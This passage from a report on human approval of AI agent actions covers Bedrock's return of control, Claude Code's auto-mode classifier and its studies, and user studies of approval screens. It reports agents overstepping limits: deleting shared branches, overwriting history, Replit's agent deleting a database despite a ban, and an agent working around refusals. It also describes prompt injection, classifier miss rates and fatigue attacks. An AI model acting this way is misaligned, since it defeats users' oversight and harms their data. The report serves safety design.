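Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service on which businesses build their own agents, takes a different approach. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two built-in approval methods. With "user confirmation", the platform pauses before running a function the developer has selected and sends the function's name and parameter values to the customer's application, which shows them to a person to approve or reject. With "return of control", the platform sends the function call itself to the application, and the application's code determines what happens next.

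Suppose the retailer uses return of control and a shopper asks for £300 back. The model produces a refund call with the order number and the amount. Bedrock passes the call to the retailer's application instead of running it. Because £300 is above the £200 limit, the application sends the request to a clerk, who finds that the kettle cost £30 and corrects the amount. The application then refunds £30 through the payment system and reports the result to the agent, which writes to the shopper.

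This is an enforced gate of the kind described earlier, but the customer controls it. Operator's confirmation worked only if the model identified a step as consequential, and it missed some of those steps. The retailer's check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, provided that only the application has the credentials for the payment system.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections of kinds that had worked on earlier versions. The finished model was susceptible to 23% of them, down from 62% without any protection. Because of such attacks, AWS advises against letting a language model rate risk if it has read the same untrusted text as the agent, and recommends using fixed rules to set the final rating.

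The clerk also sees better evidence than Operator's user, who read the model's own description of what it was about to do. That description could be wrong in the same way as the action. With return of control, the clerk can see the values that the application will use. The limit in the retailer's code also stays the same even if a model update changes how often the agent asks for confirmation.

OpenAI had reason to rely on training, because browser clicks are hard to check with a rule. A rule can check the name and amount in a refund call, but a click is only a position on the screen. On an unfamiliar website, it is hard to tell without a model that a click will place an order. Connected apps are easier because their actions have names, which is probably why OpenAI can offer graded permissions for them. A customer that wants a firm checkpoint should prefer an agent that acts through named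 tools over one that operates a browser.

Bedrock's methods require more work from the customer. The retailer has to build the approval screen and decide what happens when no clerk answers, since AWS leaves timeouts and escalation to the application. Return of control applies to a whole group of actions, so if lookups and refunds share a group, the application has to handle the lookups too. A small retailer without programmers may be safer with a supplier's ready-made approval card than with a poorly built approval step of its own.

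The user in "user confirmation" may also be the wrong person to approve an action. AWS says that both methods suit cases in which the person using the application is also the approver. At the refund desk, that person is the shopper, who would benefit from approving a £300 refund, so the retailer has to send the question to its own staff. For separate reviewers, AWS recommends another of its products, Step Functions, which pauses the workflow and issues a token. The work continues only when the approval application returns the token with the reviewer's decision.

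### Controls a customer can ask for

These products show that the following controls are technically available, though not all in one product.

| Control | Existing example | What to ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A user can pause a dot from its profile menu | Does it stop at once or finish the current action? |
| Edit | With return of control, the application can change a call's values before running it | Can the reviewer correct an amount, or only approve or reject it? |
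| Reject | ChatGPT's approval card has a button to deny the action | Can the agent try the same thing through another tool? |
| Resume | Step Functions continues from where it paused | How long can a request wait before it expires? |
| Live view | Operator's users could watch the browser and take it over | Can a manager watch, or only the person who started the task? |
| Log | AWS tells customers to record the reviewer, the times, the action, the decision and any escalation | Can the customer export the record? |

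Resuming is harder to engineer than it looks. On AgentCore, a newer AWS service for running agents, badly written code that waits for approval can block the signal that shows the agent is still working, so the platform ends the session after 15 minutes. If the clerk doesn't respond in that time, the shopper's request may have to start again.

Standing approvals need limits. AWS allows a reviewer to approve a pattern of action once and let later matches through, but it advises tying each approval to a specific command, set of values or resource, and making it revocable. Under that advice, a reviewer could always allow refunds of up to £25 to the original card, but not all refunds, because that would remove the check on refunds altogether. Revoking an approval may also leave the agent's access in place. In ChatGPT, changing an app's permission level doesn't disconnect the app, so a customer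 that wants to cut off access has to disconnect the account as well.

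## Claude Code: what happened when users approved every command

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reads and edits a developer's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can be as harmless as listing a folder or as serious as deleting a company's database. Claude Code used to ask the developer before every file edit and command. Anthropic found that developers approved nearly everything, and in 2026 it handed most of those decisions to a second AI model.

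### From manual approval to auto mode

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. It launched as a preview for the Team plan on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic said in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most of its other Claude apps on those plans would switch the following week.

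In August, auto mode was still optional on the Enterprise plan and for companies that use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Aleinikov (2026) described that default in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on 28 September. Sessions still start in manual mode in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as do scripted runs for which nobody has chosen a mode. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default.

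Administrators can turn auto mode off or set a different default. A business whose rules require a developer to approve each command should do so, because otherwise a software update can let a classifier approve commands instead, with only an on-screen notice.

A setting that mentions approval may not guarantee that a person approves the action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, tested the Claude app in May and June with the setting "Needs approval". Claude sometimes let an automated reviewer approve an action without telling the user. The action in the study's example was only creating an email draft, but a customer that has promised its clients human approval would want to know that this can happen.

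### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks:

1. The customer's own rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to a person, and an "allow" rule lets it through.
2. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review, apart from some protected files. Developers can usually undo these edits, because version-control software keeps the earlier text.
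3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

Auto mode ignores allow rules that let Claude run any code, because the most dangerous commands would then bypass the classifier. In a scripted run there is nobody to ask, so after repeated blocks the action doesn't run and Claude continues with other work.

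Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as it stood in March, when it worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model looked at the same material again and reasoned before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But on a set of real dangerous actions, the second stage also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

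The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the text that tools return. Claude's arguments therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. AWS recommends the same separation when a model rates risk. However, the classifier may lack the information to judge what an action will affect. If Claude looks up a list of running jobs and cancels one by its number, the classifier receives the number but not whose job it is.

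In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). Claude lists the branches on the shared server, picks out a group by name and issues a command to delete them. Auto mode should block that command, because the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the copies on her own machine. She can approve it in the conversation, but she has to name the action and the specific danger.

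She can also forbid actions in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to send code to the shared server. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if this removes her message, the classifier stops applying the ban. Anthropic advises using a deny rule when a ban must be guaranteed. Auto mode does block actions, but it relies on a model's judgement to decide which ones.

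### How developers treated the prompts

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. When Claude presented a whole plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

As with a refund clerk's low override rate, 97% approval could just mean that most of the commands were harmless. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but plans are also easier to disagree with, because a developer may reject one only to change a step, before any work has begun.

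Rejecting some plans also doesn't show that users judged the rest independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an agent that randomly favoured one of two defensible choices at each of four decisions. The specialists made the choice the agent favoured 86% of the time, and more than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

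Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic regards many of these rules as nearly equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, which switches off almost all prompts and safety checks. Auto mode gives such sessions a reviewer they previously lacked.

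Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also stepped in more often. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, as Blockchain News reported. Users with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. They also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user), compared with about 5% for new users. Many had in effect moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

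Growing trust may not be the only reason for this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), cautions that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Independent data suggest that users intervene less. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves a user who is watching little time to notice and stop a bad command.

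### The test with 1,053 people

To find out whether people read the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

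The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

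The classifier and an inattentive person together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is the approval fatigue that other writers describe. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A business that only reduces the number of prompts shouldn't expect its reviewers to become reliable.

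### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the study in the article announcing the new default, where it also reported that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes. Whether the testers behaved as developers do at work is a bigger concern than chance, because the sample is large enough that the 95% margin of error on the testers' 13.6% is about two percentage points.

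The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. A developer looking after her company's live database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Developers may well beat 13.6% on systems they care about, but they would have to do far better than that to match the classifier on commands like these.

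The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the vendor didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been clicking quickly all along. The study also gives no rate of false alarms. Anthropic's best figure for that is the 0.4% from March, measured on its own employees' work.

The commands in the study were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier trained to recognise danger. Anthropic's March test used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when someone asked Claude to "clean up the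 PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the rate may have changed.

The set of 52 cases also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because it came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions instead of an artificial setting. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows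 from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

These figures are consistent with the controlled study, but they don't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and the cautious ones may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The result also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor matters, the share of those sessions with serious harm would look smaller. Neither percentage is the rate of harm across all sessions.

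Anthropic commissioned outside companies to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections, running 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Repeating a scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one, though, and if each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is still consistent with a true success rate of about 4%. With auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

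The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the controlled study would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

### Vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of auto mode on a harder problem. It used 128 requests for routine work on software systems, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with a clear aim but deliberately vague limits. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Among the actions that the classifier itself reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.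 The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were unlike ordinary use.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). That looks better than the April result, but 24 actions are too few for a firm comparison. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier approved ten on one occasion and 16 on another, whereas an enforced rule would have given the same answer each time.

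Using a stronger model as the classifier cut misses to one in 24, but that figure was misleading. The model had refused every request to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. A customer comparing suppliers should therefore ask for both the miss rate and the wrongful-block rate, measured on the same version of the product.

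Most of the misses came from a lack of information rather than poor judgement. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code and two other coding agents, which together proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files but didn't say to delete only her own. An outside reviewer couldn't have applied that restriction without knowing about it. Human approval has an advantage here because the user knows whose files she meant, but only if she reads the approval prompt.

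She could also write the restriction down. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent could touch, the miss rate for Claude Code's classifier on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The agents also behaved better in 384 new runs with the limits stated. None of the three proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

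This is the most useful finding for a customer because it takes so little effort to apply. However, real instructions will be less complete than the researchers' sentences, which they derived from the answer key. Customers also have to think of the limits themselves, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask questions. If Claude had asked something like "Only your own files?", the customer's answer would often have supplied the missing rule.

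### What people should still approve

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, after the controlled study, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. (Production systems are the live ones that a business and its customers depend on.)

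This advice partly conflicts with the study, since the people who should review those changes are presumably no more alert than the testers. The advice makes most sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate. Auto mode allows this, because an "ask" rule still sends matching actions to a person. A company could let the classifier handle hundreds of routine commands a day and have an engineer approve the two or three that change the live database. It would still need to check whether the engineer catches mistakes.

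The same applies to the retailer's refund clerks. In the earlier calculation, checking a £40 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong was worthwhile because the clerk caught half of all errors. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the check saves only about 5p (1% × £40 × 0.136) and still costs 15p. It would break even at a refund of about £110. At the testers' 5% rate after 50 prompts, the break-even point would be £300, above the £200 limit at which the retailer's approvals begin.

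A rate measured on code may not apply to refunds, because a clerk comparing a £300 refund with the price of a £30 kettle has a much easier job than a tester reading an unfamiliar shell command. The retailer could measure its own rate using Anthropic's method, by adding a few wrong refunds to the approval queue each week, blocking their payment, and counting how many the clerks reject.

Automated review is cheap enough to change the calculation. If a classifier cost 1p per refund, it would need to catch only 2.5% of errors on £40 refunds to pay for itself. Neither the 89% nor the 13.6% carries over to refunds, but 2.5% is a low threshold. The retailer could keep its fixed rules for amounts and cards, use a classifier for checks that can't be coded as rules, such as whether the shopper's message describes a fault at all, and give its clerks a short queue of large refunds with time to look at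 each one.

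## User studies of permission rules and approval screens

A fixed rule reduces the number of actions a reviewer must check only if the person who writes it is willing to decide in advance. Most people in an August 2026 experiment were unwilling to do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who wrote their own rules let an agent exceed its task more often than people who approved each action separately.

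### Rules that users write in advance

Yan analysed results from 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted, simulated day in a session that took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant dealt with email and appointments in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and loose ends in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

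Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approval of every action** (34 people): the participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people): an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- **Standing rules** (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

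| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups.

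The rules stopped so little overreach because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, 199 triggered an approval prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. "Never" rules blocked another 31, and "allow" rules let the remaining 15 through. Participants had therefore approved, at a prompt, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

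That explains why they saw so many prompts, but not why they approved two thirds of them. Selection partly explains the approvals, because people who wrote "never" saw no prompt for those actions, so the people who did see prompts were more permissive. Selection can't explain the whole result, since the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risky cases, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

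The definition of overreach is also debatable, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of people approved even when deciding on every action. Without that call, approval rates are about 32% for the every-action group and 61% for the standing-rules group, so the gap doesn't depend on it. A bigger weakness is that Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

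For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without affecting any required action. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what the assistant would try to do. But "ask" gave less protection than it seems to. In 56 cases, participants were prompted about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24. This supports the retailer's decision to forbid account deletion outright.

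A rule such as "never delete anything" also needs software that can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier for this, but it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. A retailer with a dozen tools can avoid the problem by labelling its tools by hand.

Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the gap is that Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what would happen, while the testers read shell commands.

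### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A clear description of one action can still mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user permits that tool and has approved that recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

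Consequence-oriented approval, a November 2026 design, puts four things on the screen. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own description. It states the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It also links to the events behind that statement and marks any gaps in the record. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

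The statement comes from a monitor that tracks what went into each file. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth from them, the fourth inherits the history of all three, even if the agent copied from only one. This produces some unnecessary warnings, but it keeps sensitive sources in the record.

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

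| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Reorganising them improved results by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so this gain may not be real. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the new screen.

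People shown the fuller screen caught 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than people shown the short description, but they took 17 seconds longer and rejected about six more of every 100 safe requests. At the earlier invented rates of £18 an hour for the clerk and £10 for each wrongful rejection, the extra reading time costs the retailer about 8p per check and the lost goodwill 58p. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the fuller screen saves more than it costs on refunds above roughly £215. The difference in wrongful rejections was only seven requests out of 120 and may be due to chance, but a retailer comparing screens should still count them.

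In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions by two small AI models. Attack runs ending in a violation fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. Blocking every uncertain case with this incomplete record reduced completed legitimate work to 77%. How well the approach works therefore depends on how much of the agent's activity the supplier records.

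Better presentation can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the third, a new screen showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

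These studies also show why the screen should use a record of what actually happened. In one food order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

### Commands that hide their effects

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being open to attacks that would make them do so. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody looked at the action. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge it. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

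A typical uninformative prompt is a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. A prompt can also omit relevant facts about the user's computer. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players judge such requests. One request was to read a settings file, which is harmless on some machines but exposes passwords for online services on others, and the players couldn't tell which kind of machine it was.

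The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people post about disasters and not the thousands of commands that worked. They are better evidence of how failures happen. User review was only one of several causes. The AI model's mistakes contributed to the failures in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to those in 218.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the changes an agent has made. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds the changes in a separate area while the agent works, then lists the files added, changed, renamed or deleted so the user can decide whether to keep the changes. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts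 the user for approval before the agent opens a sensitive file.

The retailer could treat refunds similarly. The agent would prepare them during the day, and a clerk would see one list of shoppers, amounts and cards before any money moved. Shoppers would wait longer, so this suits large refunds better than small ones.

### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real figure may well be higher, since people tend to overstate their own diligence.

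Most respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Interviewees also considered whether they could recover from a mistake. One relied on backups and version control but still preferred to delete files personally.

Interviewees dropped these habits when they faced deadlines. One said they had three hours to deliver some work, and that they read nothing the agent produced and only tested it afterwards. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry. That is a good reason for the retailer not to let its agent raise its own refund limit after 50 approvals in a row.

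Rejections can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A clerk who rejects a £300 refund may object only to the card it would go to, or may want the shopper to get nothing. An agent that receives only the rejection might issue £300 in store credit instead. The screen should let the clerk choose between rejecting one action and ruling out every route to the same outcome.

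Records of actual reviews support practitioners' accounts of reviewers becoming less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked agents' code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. The study was observational, so some reviewers may have approved more because the code improved or because they had learned which agents to trust.

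### When to ask during a long task

Checking an agent's work only at the end means fewer interruptions, but an early mistake may spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model for choosing when to check along the way. They first watched eight people use existing agents. Most checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

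The model gives each step a probability of success and assumes that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of a clean run is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Suppose the user has confirmed step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)].

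C is the time to confirm the result at step j. D is the time to find the error, F is the time to explain the fix, and R is the agent's time to redo steps m to j. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from step x, and the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. A program works backwards from the last step, and at each step it chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest total.

In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time, the third 90%, and the last two 85% each. After the user confirms step 1, the best schedule is to check again after steps 2 and 3, then let the agent run to the end.

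Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the checkpoints made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

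These savings probably overstate the benefit with a reliable agent, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. The study also compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule beats a simple rule such as checking every fourth step.

The model includes time but not harm, and it assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, so it suits the preparation before an irreversible action. For example, a retailer might ask its agent to refund 300 shoppers for a recalled kettle. The agent finds the orders, matches the cards, calculates the amounts and makes the payments. A check after the first step could catch a search for the wrong kettle before the agent builds on it. The retailer still needs the check before payment, even if the agent is usually right, because the money may not be recoverable.

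### An approval screen for the refund desk

Suppose the agent now asks to refund £300 for a kettle that cost £30. The retailer could use the findings to design the clerk's screen, though the evidence for some findings is much better than for others.

| What the clerk needs | In the £300 case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The effect, not only the command | "Pays £300 to the original card. The kettle cost £30." | An experiment with 80 volunteers, and public reports of file damage |
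| Whether anyone can undo it | "You can cancel until 15:40." | Public reports and practitioners' own accounts |
| The earlier steps | "The agent ordered a replacement at 14:10." | The same experiment, but the gain over a plain log is uncertain |
| Time to read | The payment waits, and the clerk has no target for approvals per hour | Interviews and a survey |
| Few enough requests | Small refunds never reach this queue | Review records and a simulation |

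The line about undoing the payment needs care. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. Under these categories, cancelling a payment before it is sent counts as restoration, while asking the shopper to send £270 back is compensation at best.

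*Can You Undo It?* also argues that an undo command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act alone. Somebody needs a copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a recovery method they have tested. Restoring it must leave later work intact. If the agent changes a shopper's address on Monday and she corrects it on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's version on Wednesday would erase her correction.

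None of these experiments varied how long reviewers had to decide, so the retailer has no tested minimum review time. The median of 33 seconds for the most detailed screen is a reasonable starting point for staffing, since a clerk who must decide on a request every ten seconds can't read a screen that detailed.

Yan's study also weakens the case for fewer requests. Participants with standing rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but let more overreach through. Fewer requests give the clerk a chance to pay attention to each one, but the clerk also needs a reason to say no, such as a written limit to compare the refund with.

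An attacker can exploit a long queue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. Turan also modelled this tactic in the fatigue simulation described earlier. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attacker had no success with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. The retailer can guard against the tactic by limiting how many requests one shopper's account can add to the queue.

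The screen should also state accurately how long an approval lasts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found an error in how Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files, described this. Its approval prompt indicated that permission to delete files would end when the user began a new task, but the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user restarted that task. A clerk approving one refund needs to know whether the approval also covers the next one.

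## The Replit database deletion: a ban the platform did not enforce

In July 2025 a programming agent from Replit deleted a database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. Replit is a web platform on which people create apps by describing them in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin had stated the ban in a chat message, but Replit's software still let the agent write directly to the database that held his real data.

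### What happened

Lemkin wanted to build "a commercial grade app", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, and the app ran on a database of business contacts. By SaaStr's own account, the work had taken more than 100 hours over nine days. He enjoyed it at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a post in which he reported $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days, and said he wasn't even angry about it.

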